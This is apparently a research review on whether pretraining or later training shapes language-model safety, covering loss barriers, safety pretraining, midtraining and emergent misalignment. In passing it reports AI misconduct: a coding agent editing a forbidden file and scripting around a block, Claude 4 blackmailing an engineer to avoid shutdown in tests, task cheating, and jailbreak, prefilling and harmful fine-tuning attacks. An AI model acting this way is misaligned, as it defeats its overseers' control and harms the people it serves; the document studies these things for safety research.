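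The researchers needed a slightly different measure of the barrier, because the loss on a line can fall before it rises. If the losses at equal intervals along a line are 0.6, 0.3, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.6, the barrier from end to end is zero, even though the loss rises by 0.3 between the two dips. Their "convexity gap" is the largest barrier on any stretch of the line, which here is 0.3. Such dips are common enough to matter. Kiss and colleagues found that in classifiers 16 times the usual width, moving a tenth of the way towards another, matched network raised accuracy by about 0.18 percentage points on average, while moving in a random direction did not help. *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (2025) also measures barriers from the dips, because accuracy dropped where the loss rose between them.

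Juneja and colleagues computed the gap for every pair of models on a task and used a clustering algorithm to sort the models into two groups. The gaps were small within each group and large between groups.

| Task | Ordinary test, larger group | Ordinary test, smaller group | Challenge set, larger group | Challenge set, smaller group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference (accuracy) | 84.4% | 83.9% | 30.1% | 9.6% |
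| Paraphrase (F1 score) | 0.879 | 0.872 | 0.436 | 0.424 |
| Grammar (correlation with the right answers) | 0.601 | 0.600 | 0.537 | 0.576 |

On the inference task, the two groups looked equally good on the ordinary test, but the 12 models in the smaller group got the shared-words questions in HANS wrong far more often. They behaved as if word order did not matter. The other 88 were sensitive to sentence structure, but they tended to accept any second sentence that was a grammatical part of the first. Even this larger group got 70% of the shared-words questions wrong.

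The paraphrase results are weaker support. The groups differed by 0.012 on the challenge set, but relative to the spread within the larger group, they differed more on the ordinary test than on the challenge set, so one group may simply contain better models. In the grammar task, the smaller group was a single model out of 48. It did unusually well on the unfamiliar sentences, but that could be due to chance.

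Other checks strengthen the evidence for the inference and paraphrase groups. The algorithm of Ainsworth and colleagues found no neurons to reorder, so differences in neuron order are unlikely to explain the groups. The researchers also followed the paraphrase models through fine-tuning. Models near the border between the groups sometimes drifted into the larger one, but those well inside either group moved closer to its centre as training continued. This is about as close as work on barriers comes to showing a basin of attraction, because it tracks how models move during training as well as the loss landscape. A stronger test would perturb a model and check whether training brought it back.

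The starting checkpoint mattered too. RoBERTa has the same design as BERT but went through longer pretraining with somewhat different settings. When the researchers fine-tuned it on the inference task, the resulting models did much better on the shared-words questions and formed no clear groups, although they differed from one another about as much as the BERT models had. The researchers suggest that the split in BERT is a sign of too little pretraining. That is plausible, but BERT and RoBERTa differ in several ways, so comparing them isn't enough to confirm it. The groups also largely disappeared in BERT itself when the researchers trained the added layer first, with everything else frozen, before ordinary fine-tuning. Some of the split therefore came from the way a random new layer disrupts a pretrained model in the first steps of fine-tuning.

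This matters for safety because one BERT checkpoint led to more than one kind of model. Pretraining narrowed the possible basins to a few, and the seed determined which one the model ended up in. Neyshabur's account, in which pretraining selects a single basin, was too simple for BERT.

### Shortcuts that survive fine-tuning

*Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues, 2022) examines how barriers relate to a network's inner workings. The researchers added a shortcut to CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The shortcut was a box three pixels wide whose position revealed the class. Networks trained on these images came to depend on the box, unlike networks trained on the plain images. The researchers found no straight low-loss path between the two kinds of network, even after reordering neurons, but they easily found curved ones.

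They then tested whether fine-tuning on clean images would remove the dependence. With a small or medium learning rate it usually did not, and the fine-tuned network stayed linearly connected to the original. In one case, the box had appeared in 60% of the original training images, and fine-tuning used 2,500 clean ones. Afterwards the network classified 75.7% of clean test images correctly, but accuracy fell to 23.6% when the researchers put the box in a random position. When they kept the box and swapped the picture underneath, the network still predicted the class the box indicated 83.4% of the time.

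A large learning rate could break the network's dependence on the box, and it also produced a barrier. Lubana and colleagues built a method on this by adding two terms to the loss. One rewards a barrier between the network and the original, and the other makes the network's internal representations similar with and without the box. In the same case, accuracy with a randomly placed box rose to 73.4%, and the network predicted the class indicated by the box only 8.75% of the time, roughly chance.

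They conjecture from such experiments that two networks rely on different features of their input if no straight low-loss path joins them, even after allowing for symmetries such as neuron order. They prove this only for a simplified case with one hidden layer. If something similar holds for language models, gentle fine-tuning could improve a model's answers on the training examples while leaving an unwanted habit from pretraining in place. However, a coloured box is much simpler than a disposition to refuse, and nobody has shown that the two respond to fine-tuning in the same way.

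### Generative and language models since then

Until recently, most of the evidence on low-loss paths between networks came from classifiers. Yao and colleagues found curved low-loss paths between two networks that generate pictures of flowers, and between two that match pictures to captions. They tested only one pair of each kind. Moving all the layers of one network towards the other at once failed, so they moved a few layers at a time and retrained after each move.

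The choice of optimiser can affect which low-loss region a language model reaches when it is trained from random weights. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) compares small GPT-2 models, of about 30 and 50 million weights, trained with AdamW and with a newer optimiser called Muon. Even after matching, the straight line between models trained with different optimisers crossed a noticeable barrier, though adding one trained bend to the path removed most of it. The paper also constructs narrow networks in which two optimisers provably settle in regions with a real barrier between them. A loss landscape can therefore have several low-loss regions, only some of which a given optimiser ever reaches.

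Most language models that people compare share some pretraining, though. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) calls a shared pretrained start the most important reason language models are linearly connected, because fine-tuning moves them so little. Qin, Qian and colleagues (2023), in *Recyclable Tuning for Continual Pre-training*, tested whether this connection holds after further pretraining. They continued RoBERTa's pretraining on biomedical papers, then on product reviews, computer science papers and news, for 12,500 steps each, and kept a checkpoint after every stage. They then fine-tuned the original and each successor on a task about chemicals and proteins. Performance dipped only slightly halfway between the resulting models' weights, but it dropped steeply between the original and a RoBERTa that they had pretrained from scratch.

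This is direct evidence that fine-tuning took earlier and later checkpoints of one model to the same low-loss region. The kind of text mattered more than the amount, since the dip was larger after the second stage than after the fourth. The contrast with the separately pretrained model is harder to interpret because Qin and colleagues blended the weights without rearranging them first. Theus and colleagues later showed that much of the barrier between such models can come from the arrangement of the weights alone.

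Experiments on current models give a similar result. Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026), in *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, used LoRA to fine-tune Qwen 3.5 models of up to 4 billion weights separately on mathematics, code, instructions, several languages and safety. They trained for up to five times the optimal length for each task. The average barrier between pairs of models grew with training but stayed below 0.35. They conclude that LoRA keeps the models inside the pretrained basin. However, a barrier of 0.35 would not count as zero by a strict standard, and full fine-tuning, which can change every weight, might give a different result.

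### Safe and unsafe fine-tunes

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of the loss barrier between a safe and an unsafe fine-tune of the same language model. Part of the difficulty is deciding which loss to use, because the unsafe model has a high loss on examples of refusals and the safe model has a high loss on examples of compliance. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm*, point out that linear connectivity requires models to have roughly equal losses on the same data, and models fine-tuned for different purposes may not. Researchers could use neutral text instead, or compare two runs of the same benign fine-tuning that used different seeds and ended with different attack success rates, as some of Fraser and colleagues' runs did.

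The experiment by Kozodoi and colleagues is the closest. They trained one of five models on safety data and the other four on ordinary skills, and found moderate barriers between pairs. When they averaged the weights of all five 4-billion-parameter models, the merged model refused at most 25.5% of harmful requests, and only 6% after the longest training. A merging method that discards small weight changes and resolves sign conflicts kept refusals as high as 68.5%. So refusals can largely disappear at a point between models that, by the researchers' reading, lie in one low-loss region. The comparison is loose because the barrier is an average over all pairs, the merged model contains only one fifth of the safety training, and the other four models were not trained to comply with harmful requests.

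*What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (2024) interpolates between the weights of two safety-trained models, one trained by a weaker method and one by a stronger. Attack success fell gradually from the weaker model to the stronger, and accuracy on ordinary inputs held up. A finding by Zhou and colleagues may explain this. When they blended the weights of two fine-tuned models, the activations at each layer were close to the same blend of the two models' activations, even where the loss was not well behaved. If the same holds for refusal, it should strengthen or weaken gradually between two fine-tunes of one checkpoint.

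*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) searched for separate minima in emergent misalignment by varying the learning schedule while fine-tuning models on bad advice, such as risky financial tips. It tested whether some runs would fit the data equally well but stay better behaved, and none clearly did. Under every schedule, lower loss on the bad advice went with more misalignment. The paper leaves open whether the runs reached one minimum or several equally harmful ones. Measuring the loss barriers between the runs would help settle this, but the paper did not do so.

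### Barriers and behaviour

Two models can behave the same way despite a high barrier between them. The swapped neurons are a toy example, and *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) provides a real one. It compares 1,225 pairs of transformers trained on the same problem in number theory, all about 99% accurate and, according to its analysis, computing the same function. When neurons were not matched, accuracy between the two models fell by 56 percentage points on average and by at least 18 in every pair. This does not contradict Lubana and colleagues' conjecture, which applies only after allowing for symmetries. That condition makes the conjecture hard to apply to transformers, because one can rarely be sure of having tried every symmetry.

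Two models can also behave differently when no barrier separates them, and Lubana and colleagues do not claim otherwise. Suppose a model predicts y as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and x₁, x₂ and y are equal in all the training data. The weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) both fit perfectly, as does every weighted average of them, so no barrier separates them. But on a new case with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the first predicts 1 and the second predicts 0. The training loss does not reflect this difference because x₁ and x₂ are always equal in the training data. Similarly, if the training data contain no harmful requests, the loss does not measure whether a model refuses them.

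This happens in language models too. In *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, Cheng and Amiri (2026) used low-loss curves to join pairs of models that had been trained further to forget particular texts. Along one curve, the scores for forgetting and retained knowledge barely moved, while a score for privacy leakage, which is best near zero, swung between −100 and +100. Juneja and colleagues joined a BERT model from each inference group by a curve of nearly constant loss, but the loss on the HANS questions rose to a peak partway along it. Whether a path has a barrier therefore depends on which loss is measured, and a path with nearly constant loss on ordinary test questions can still have a barrier on questions relevant to safety.

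## The view that pretraining decides

Suppose two checkpoints differ only in what they learned during pretraining, and a developer gives both the same later training. If safety comes from the later training, the two finished models should be about equally safe. If one is clearly safer, the difference must come from the checkpoints or from chance. Several groups have run versions of this experiment, and some difference in safety remained in most of the experiments.

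This view is plausible because a pretrained model can continue a text in the voice of almost any kind of writer, and post-training uses relatively few conversations to turn those voices into one assistant. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual assistant as a blend of whatever voices the pretraining data contains. On this account, the assistant gets its values from those voices, so a developer who wants better values should change the pretraining data.

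### What the training data say about AI

Tice and colleagues trained their four models on data that differed in its content about AI. They trained the baseline model on ordinary web text. For the second model, they used a list of keywords to remove documents about AI and about hostile machines such as HAL 9000, which made up 9.3% of the pretraining documents, and replaced them with more of the remaining text. They trained the other two on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems face a high-stakes choice. The AI chooses the misaligned action in one model's synthetic documents and the aligned action in the other's.

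In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals, or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals while appearing to follow the developers'. Language models wrote thousands of documents about each scenario, including research papers, news articles, textbook chapters and film summaries. The researchers then gave the trained models test questions with the same choices. They left 1,503 of the 4,174 questions out of the documents to see whether the effect would spread to other scenarios.

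The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action on the questions that had matching documents. The researchers tried several opening instructions after post-training, and the table includes two of them.

| Pretraining data | Before post-training | After: "You are an AI assistant" | After: "You are a helpful, honest, and harmless AI assistant" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 44.7% | 41.0% | 33.5% |
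| Documents about AI removed | 30.9% | 31.4% | 27.7% |
| Misaligned AI added | 50.8% | 26.8% | 20.9% |
| Aligned AI added | 9.2% | 12.4% | 9.3% |

Before post-training, the rates for the baseline and the model trained on text about aligned AI were 35.5 percentage points apart. After identical post-training, the gap was 28.6 points under the first instruction, 24.2 under the second, and 21.7 with no description of the assistant. Three to four fifths of the difference therefore remained after training on more than two million conversations. The gap also appeared on held-out questions, where the rates under the first instruction were 38.8% and 9.6%.

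The third row doesn't fit, because the model trained on documents about misaligned AI was the worst before post-training but did better than the baseline under every instruction after the same post-training. When the researchers added such documents only in midtraining, or only in a short stage after it, the finished models were worse than the baseline, as one would expect. They have no explanation for the discrepancy.

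It could be chance, because each row is a single pretraining run. The study's error bars cover variation across eight ways of presenting the questions, and a second run with another seed might differ by more than that. The result for documents about aligned AI has more support. The researchers trained six models on them, with and without the keyword filter and with the documents added at different times. Under the first instruction, each of the six chose the misaligned action between 10% and 21% of the time after post-training, compared with 41% for the baseline.

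The results from those six models also show that the documents need not be in the training data from the start. One model was trained on them only in the last billion tokens before post-training, half of which were synthetic, and it finished at 14.4%, close to the 12.4% of the model trained on them throughout. A developer could therefore take an ordinary checkpoint and get most of the benefit with about 0.2% more training. This still supports the claim that the checkpoint matters, but it only weakly supports the idea that a model's values form early and then stay fixed.

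There are other reasons to be cautious about generalizing the result. The safety examples in post-training did not target scenarios like these, and examples that did might have closed more of the gap. Stories about kind and steadfast AI companions were much less effective than documents that closely resembled the test. Post-training also removed most of the differences between the models in traits such as narcissism, as measured by a personality questionnaire.

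### Training the finished models further

Tice and colleagues then fine-tuned their finished models on 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python exercises. The models kept roughly the misalignment rates they had after post-training, so the differences between them also remained. Under some theories, benign fine-tuning like this should have pulled the models back towards their pretrained behaviour. An early draft of the study had reported a return towards the rates before post-training, but the researchers withdrew that finding when a run with more data failed to reproduce it.

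Fine-tuning on bad advice, by contrast, produced emergent misalignment in all four models. The researchers used LoRA to train them on dangerous medical tips, risky financial tips or reckless suggestions about extreme sports, and none of the four pretraining datasets gave consistent protection. After fine-tuning on the financial tips, the model whose pretraining data included text about aligned AI recommended "absolute censorship" when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

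The marble in the tilted landscape behaves similarly. Its starting point affects where it ends up only when the push is weak. The resemblance is only suggestive, because the experiment measured where the models ended up, not whether any attractor had disappeared.

*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) studied the same question with artificial tasks, which require little enough compute to allow many pretraining runs. Each task had an aligned and a misaligned version, and the experimenters varied how much of the misaligned version was in the pretraining data. They then trained the model on the aligned version, and after that on a narrow set of misaligned examples. The pretraining mix hardly affected how widely the misalignment spread for easy tasks, but affected it more for harder ones, apparently because the model needed earlier exposure to build on. Pretraining may therefore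 limit what narrow fine-tuning can bring out, even where it doesn't prevent misalignment from spreading.

### Refusals learned in pretraining

The strongest evidence about refusals comes from *Safety Pretraining*, in which Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.7 billion weights. They scored web documents from 0 (safe) to 5 (very harmful), rewrote the moderately harmful ones to explain the danger, and turned the worst into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request. They also added moral lessons written like educational web pages and marked harmful passages with a special tag.

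Before any post-training, a model pretrained on the raw documents complied with 44% of harmful prompts, and the safety-pretrained model with 11%. Both then went through nearly identical instruction training that included refusals, and their attack success rates fell almost to zero. When the researchers then fine-tuned both models on GSM8K, a standard set of school mathematics problems, the rate rose to 38.8% in the ordinary model and 8.4% in the safety-pretrained one.

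One would expect this pattern if pretraining decided the outcome and post-training only covered it up. Maini and colleagues sum up their interpretation as "alignment is not unlearning". Models with near-zero attack success rates can still differ greatly in how close they are to losing their refusals.

The researchers also tested the ingredients separately, each time measuring the attack success rate after the mathematics training:

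- Raw documents: 38.8%
- Only the safest documents: 43.8%
- With rewritten harmful documents: 33.6%
- With refusal dialogues as well: 25.1%
- With moral lessons as well: 20.0%

Removing harmful text made the model slightly less safe. The researchers think that a model that never sees such text doesn't learn how to respond to it. The tags brought the rate down to about 8%, but it was about 30% when the researchers introduced them only during instruction training, after ordinary pretraining. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond Safe Data* that the tags are much less effective without SafeBeam, a method of generating text that discards candidate continuations likely to lead to the tag. The model's safety therefore depends on both its weights and how the developer runs it.

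### Values and refusals

Minder and colleagues separated two kinds of safety that earlier studies had measured one at a time. They wrote a constitution, a list of principles for the assistant, and had a language model use it to write first-person comments on pretraining documents. About one document in ten received a comment. The comments averaged 53 tokens and added 0.55% to the training data.

They compared three main starting checkpoints, each with 3 billion weights and trained on 500 billion tokens. One model was never trained on the comments, one was trained on them throughout pretraining, and one was trained on them only in midtraining. The last two were trained on the same tokens, so any difference between them should come from timing. All three then had the same post-training on 300,000 conversations, whose answers expressed the persona from the constitution. In the standard mix,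 10% of the conversations concerned safety.

The researchers tested values with questions about the constitution and with moral dilemmas that the training had not targeted. In one dilemma, an AI discovers that someone has faked results in the trial of a life-saving drug, and it must either report the fraud or hide it to keep the drug available. On the dilemmas, the model that had seen the comments from the start chose the risky option 18 or 19 percentage points less often than the other two. The model that had seen them only in midtraining did no better than the one that had never seen them.

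Next they varied the share of safety conversations in post-training from 0% to 60%, keeping the total number of conversations fixed. The early-comment model scored highest on values at every setting, and adding safety conversations hardly changed any model's score. But jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals, succeeded much less often once the mix contained any safety conversations, with little further change above 5%. Pretraining still had some influence on jailbreak resistance, because models trained on the comments, either from the start or in midtraining, resisted better than models trained without them. However, adding the comments in midtraining worked at least as well as including them from the start.

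The result on values conflicts with Tice and colleagues' finding that documents added late worked nearly as well. Differences between the tests may explain this. Their documents about aligned AI described situations much like the test questions, while the dilemmas required the model to apply principles to unfamiliar cases. Spreading a principle across half a trillion tokens of varied text may help more with unfamiliar cases, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to show whether the tests explain the conflict.

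Even the early-comment model needed suitable post-training. When the researchers replaced the persona's answers with ordinary ones to the same prompts, the model's advantage on the dilemmas largely disappeared. Post-training has to connect the assistant to the persona that pretraining created, which Minder and colleagues call "persona binding". They found direct evidence of this link by removing from the post-training data every conversation that cited certain articles of the constitution. The early-comment model could have learned of those articles only in pretraining, yet it still cited them at 21% of its usual rate, while the model that had never seen the comments didn't cite them at all.

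Further training then weakened refusals regardless of the starting checkpoint. After 60,000 examples from chemistry education, the models' attack success rate on direct harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, and early comments gave no clear protection. The lead in values shrank less and did not disappear. Mixing 3,000 safety conversations into the chemistry data kept the attack success rate at about 2% for every model.

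This fits poorly with the mathematics experiment by Maini and colleagues, in which the better starting checkpoint preserved refusals well. Their pretraining data contained refusals, which the comments did not, and the later fine-tuning used a different subject. Minder and colleagues also gave the pretrained model from *Safety Pretraining* their own post-training. It refused fewer harmless requests (17.3%, down from 33.2%), but its attack success rate rose. So the choice of post-training changed how safe the finished model was, even with a checkpoint designed for safety.

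### When the safety data arrive

If early training has a lasting influence, safety data should work best when introduced at the first token. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, tested this with the rewritten documents, refusals and tags from *Safety Pretraining*. They trained models of 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens and introduced the safety data at the start, after 20% of the tokens, or after 60%. Until the safety data was introduced, the models trained only on safe documents, and a fourth model trained only on safe documents throughout.

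The best time to introduce the safety data depended on how the researchers generated the models' answers. With ordinary sampling, starting after 20% or 60% of pretraining gave the safest models both before and after instruction training. After fine-tuning on school mathematics, starting at about 20% was best. With SafeBeam, starting at the beginning of pretraining was best. This makes sense because SafeBeam relies on a strong association between the tag and harmful text, which longer exposure strengthens. Models trained on the safety data earlier also separated harmful from harmless text more cleanly in their internal activations, but they weren't the safest with ordinary sampling.

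Models that started on safety data later also saw less of it, so the experiment mixes timing with amount. Sam and colleagues note that amount alone cannot explain the results, because more safety data did not always produce a safer model. They suggest that a model may need a general grasp of language before it can learn well from safety data, but this is a guess. The differences could also partly reflect chance variation between pretraining runs. The repeated measurements in their attack results come from sampling each model's answers several times, so they don't measure that variation.

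The evidence is mixed on whether pretraining decides a model's safety. Two models with the same design and the same number of training tokens differed in safety after identical later training, an example of path dependence. But their safety ranking changed with the way they generated text, so neither starting checkpoint was consistently safer.

### Reflections need matching post-training

Li and colleagues' comparison best separates the effects of pretraining and post-training, because they changed each one independently. They cut pretraining documents into segments of up to about 100 words and had a small classifier add a verdict after each segment, either "Safe" or "Unsafe" with the type of harm. The text ended after an "Unsafe" verdict, which taught the model to stop there. Post-training answers could include the same kind of verdict.

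They trained models with 1.7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, with the verdicts in neither stage, one stage or both. Then they attacked the models in two ways. A prefilling attack writes the first few characters of a harmful answer and lets the model continue. A suffix attack ends the request with a string of characters that a search procedure has chosen to make the model comply. The table gives the share of unsafe answers.

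| Where the verdicts appeared | Prefilling attack | Suffix attack (AdvBench requests) |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 64.2% | 35.7% |
| Pretraining only | 65.5% | 60.2% |
| Post-training only | 17.7% | 7.4% |
| Both | 7.5% | 1.6% |

Including verdicts in pretraining alone did not help against the first attack, and against the second the model did worse than one trained without verdicts. Including them in post-training produced most of the improvement, and also including them in pretraining cut the remaining failures by more than half. How much the checkpoint helped therefore depended on post-training, much as it did with persona binding.

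When an attacker fine-tuned the models on harmful answers, the habit of giving verdicts disappeared quickly if the model had learned it only in post-training, and it also lasted longer if the model had learned it in pretraining as well. This protection assumed that the developer controlled the fine-tuning, mixed in about 30 of the original examples and prompted the model to begin with a verdict. Without the examples and the prompt, which anyone who downloads an open model can leave out, the attack success rate rose from 0% to 20.75% after benign fine-tuning and from 7% to 79.5% after harmful fine-tuning.

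Li and colleagues also built an artificial medical world to show why clean data may not be enough. Its documents stated which drugs cause which outcomes, and the only harmful act was naming, on request, a drug that would cause a dangerous outcome. They removed every document that did this, but a small model could still work out the answers from harmless statements about side effects, and prefilling attacks succeeded 30.6% of the time. Removing all mention of dangerous outcomes nearly eliminated the problem but cut accuracy on legitimate questions from 73.5% to 53.9%. When they kept the side effects and added verdicts, attacks succeeded 7.6% of the time and accuracy was 75.0%.

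### A different start or a different basin?

The studies by Tice, Maini, Minder, Sam, Li and their colleagues are fairly good evidence that a checkpoint can affect the safety of the model trained from it, but they don't show that the checkpoints lie in different basins of attraction. The researchers changed the training data and compared behaviour. None of them measured a loss barrier between their models or mapped a basin boundary, and at least two simpler mechanisms could produce the same results.

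The first is unfinished convergence. In a landscape with a single valley, L(x) = x²/2, each step of gradient descent multiplies x by 1 − η, where η is the learning rate. If η is 0.01, two marbles that start 1 apart are still 0.61 apart after 50 steps. In the experiment with documents about AI, the smallest share of the gap that remained after post-training was about the same. The marbles are in the same basin, and with enough steps they would meet.

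The second is a direction in weight space along which the training loss does not change. The earlier model predicts y as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and trains on examples in which x₁, x₂ and y are all equal. The loss depends only on w₁ + w₂, so every step changes both weights by the same amount and leaves their difference fixed. A model that starts at (0.8, 0) ends at (0.9, 0.1), and one that starts at (0, 0.8) ends at (0.1, 0.9). The two models make different predictions whenever x₁ and x₂ differ, and more training on such examples will never bring them together, even though there is no barrier between them. Each starting difference leads to its own end point, and small changes in the starting weights produce small changes in the final weights.

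This mechanism fits the benign fine-tuning results of Tice and colleagues especially well. Changing how a model would treat its successor does little to lower the loss on Python exercises and multiple-choice questions, so the differences persist. The mechanism also fits emergent misalignment, because training on bad advice does affect the relevant behaviour, and all the models became misaligned.

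Experimenters could tell these possibilities apart by post-training from intermediate starting points. Two of the models Tice and colleagues published came from the same pretraining checkpoint and were then midtrained, one with the documents on aligned AI and one without. Because the models share that checkpoint, experimenters could blend their weights in small steps, give every blend the same post-training, and plot the misalignment rates. A gradual slope would suggest a neutral direction or slow convergence. A sudden jump would suggest a basin boundary, and further runs near the jump could test whether the boundary was smooth. Post-training the original two models for much longer would also help, since the gap between their misalignment rates should shrink if the cause is slow convergence.

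### Small models and short post-training

All the models in these experiments were small. Most had 1.7 billion weights, and the largest had 6.9 billion. The open model mentioned earlier has a trillion, nearly 600 times as many as most of them and about 145 times as many as the largest.

The evidence on how model size matters covers only a narrow range. In the study by Minder and colleagues, early comments had an advantage over late ones on the moral dilemmas of about 4 points in a model of 1.7 billion weights trained on 100 billion tokens, and 19 points in a model of 3 billion weights trained on 500 billion tokens. Li and colleagues found that verdicts in pretraining still helped at 4 billion weights. But in their models that had learned the verdicts only in post-training, the ability to recognise unsafe text improved quickly with size, so a large model may need less help from pretraining.

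These studies also used lighter post-training than the leading developers do. Tice and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation, and the others relied on supervised fine-tuning. None used reinforcement learning, although some developers now use about as much computing power for it as for pretraining. In OpenAI's midtraining experiment, the effects of the earlier data tended to disappear after reasoning training.

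## The view that later training decides

The AI Futures Project thinks models get most of their values after pretraining. The group had published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which an AI system acquires goals that its developers never intended. When critics replied that such stories could teach models to misbehave, the group gave this view as its reason for not being worried.

### Training in values, then in reasoning

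In this argument, phase 1 of training is pretraining. In phase 2A, developers reinforce answers that fit the values they want the model to have, such as honesty or a refusal to help with bombs. In phase 2B, they train the model on problems with checkable answers, in mathematics, coding or web browsing, and reinforce whatever strategies succeed.

The group's example for phase 2A is Anthropic's Claude 4. Claude shows an interest in altruism and animal rights, as its developer does. Most people who write on the internet care less about these things, and most fictional robots don't care at all. Even Claude's unintended faults, such as flattering users, look more like results of what post-training rewarded than like behavior learned from science fiction.

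The example for phase 2B is a coding agent at the software company Replit. Its instructions told it not to edit a certain file, but it did so because that was the easiest way to solve its problem. When Replit blocked its access, it wrote a script to get around the block, then tried to persuade users to make the edit. The group expects more of this behavior as training on hard problems grows, because a drive to succeed and to gain power helps with almost any problem. So on the view that later training decides a model's safety, that training could also make the model unsafe.

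The group also argues from computing power. It expected reasoning training to grow from between 1 and 10 per cent of all training compute to about half by 2026. It expects a phase's share of the compute to be somewhat related to how much that phase shapes the model's values, though it says it knows of no formal argument for this.

The experimental evidence for this view comes from Hu and colleagues at Anthropic, who in 2025 trained Claude on invented documents that described Claude as habitually cheating on tasks. The model then cheated more. Post-training that only taught it how to format its answers left some of this tendency in place, but every kind of post-training that addressed its behaviour reduced the cheating sharply. A slight increase remained in one of those conditions, which Hu and colleagues acknowledge but do not explain.

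Readers of the AI Futures Project post raised two main objections. One was that post-training may only determine a model's behavior in situations like those it covered, and that elsewhere the model falls back on characters it learned in pretraining. The other was that a capable pretrained model might fake its new values during phase 2A to protect its old ones. The AI Futures Project replied that a model could only do this if it were good at pursuing goals by the end of pretraining. The group expects that ability to come from phase 2B, which would mostly replace any earlier goals.

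Anthropic has since found evidence for the fallback objection in Claude 4. In tests with a fictional company, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, attribute this largely to a gap in the safety training, which consisted almost entirely of chat. When the model acted as an agent with tools, it reverted to what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave in dramatic stories. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and improvements of this kind lasted through reinforcement learning.

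They also doubt that training for capability caused the blackmail, partly because behaviour improved during reinforcement learning. But they ran that test on tasks aimed at harmlessness, so it provides little evidence about what phase 2B does.

Later training could close the gap too. Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful option in 22% of cases, averaged over three such tests. Training on three million tokens of conversations in which the assistant advises a user on an ethical dilemma, but never faces the dilemma itself, cut the rate to about 1%. In this case pretraining seems to have shaped behaviour that later training had not covered, and a fairly small amount of later training was enough to change it.

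### Midtraining before heavy reasoning training

OpenAI tested whether the effects that Tice and colleagues had found would persist after the sort of reasoning training that leading developers use. It made three versions of a pretrained model the size of o4-mini, a small reasoning model that it released in 2025. It trained one on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about aligned AI (about 340 million tokens), another on the same number of documents about misaligned AI, and the third on neither. It then gave all three the same supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions. OpenAI left out safety training, which could have hidden or amplified the effect of the documents.

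The results depended on how closely the tests resembled the documents:

- **Multiple-choice questions from Tice and colleagues.** The three models finished in the expected order, with the one trained on aligned AI at the top. The differences were smaller than in the original study and all three scored much higher. They shrank further on the questions that had no matching documents.
- **Seven tests in chat form, including deception and blackmail.** On five of them, the models trained on aligned and misaligned AI scored about the same. The first did better on blackmail, and the second did better on a benchmark of concern for human well-being. Both did at least as well as the model that had seen neither set of documents.
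- **Agent tasks, such as coding problems that a model can only pass by cheating.** The average scores of the three models did not differ significantly. The model trained on aligned AI was the best at two of the tasks and the worst at another.

After reasoning training, the misaligned documents still made a clear difference on the multiple-choice questions, so OpenAI's summary that their effects tend to disappear is a little too strong there. The finding that the effect did not carry over to realistic tasks is better supported. On those tasks, further reinforcement learning made more difference than the documents did.

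This is good evidence against relying on documents of this kind, but only partial evidence that later training overwrites a model's values. If the documents never taught anything that applied to agent tasks, reasoning training had nothing to erase there. The experiment also used one run per condition and added the documents after pretraining, so it doesn't show what half a trillion tokens of different text would have done. The results are also somewhat at odds with the group's fears about phase 2B, since scores on six of the seven chat tests rose during reinforcement learning that contained no safety data.

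### A few contrary examples

A more direct test is to give a model one set of values and then train it on examples that favour another. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) does this in an invented world where an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. The clerk can follow a Charter that shares work fairly among qualified crews, or pick the cheapest crew. The researchers midtrained copies of GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion weights, on 190 million tokens about one policy or the other. They then fine-tuned each copy on 8,192 example assignments in which both policies gave the same answer.

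When the researchers tested the models on cases where the policies disagreed, the Charter model followed the Charter 90% of the time and the profit model chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. Identical fine-tuning had left the difference in place, as in the studies by Tice, Minder and their colleagues. They then repeated the fine-tuning with 164 of the examples, or 2%, changed to favour the opposite policy. After that, the Charter model followed the Charter only 13% of the time, and the profit model chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time.

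The earlier model that predicts y as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ shows how so few examples can matter. Its predictions on new cases depended on its starting weights only because x₁ and x₂ were equal in every example. Suppose instead that x₁ and y are 1 in every example, while x₂ is 1 in 98% of them and 0 in the rest. Only the weights (1, 0) fit all the data, and training converges to them from any starting weights, though slowly. With half the squared error as the loss and a learning rate of 0.1, the remaining distance halves about every 700 steps.

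This result supports the view that later training decides, but it undermines the argument from computing power. A tiny amount of later data outweighed a very large amount of earlier data because it was the only later data relevant to the choice.

Reinforcement learning also weakened the effect of the midtraining, even without contrary examples. In a version of the experiment with Gemma 4, an open model from Google, Charter midtraining gave an advantage of 34% over a control after supervised fine-tuning but only 8% after reinforcement learning on the same ambiguous task, when the model answered without reasoning first. When it reasoned first, it sometimes quoted the Charter word for word and still chose the cheapest crew.

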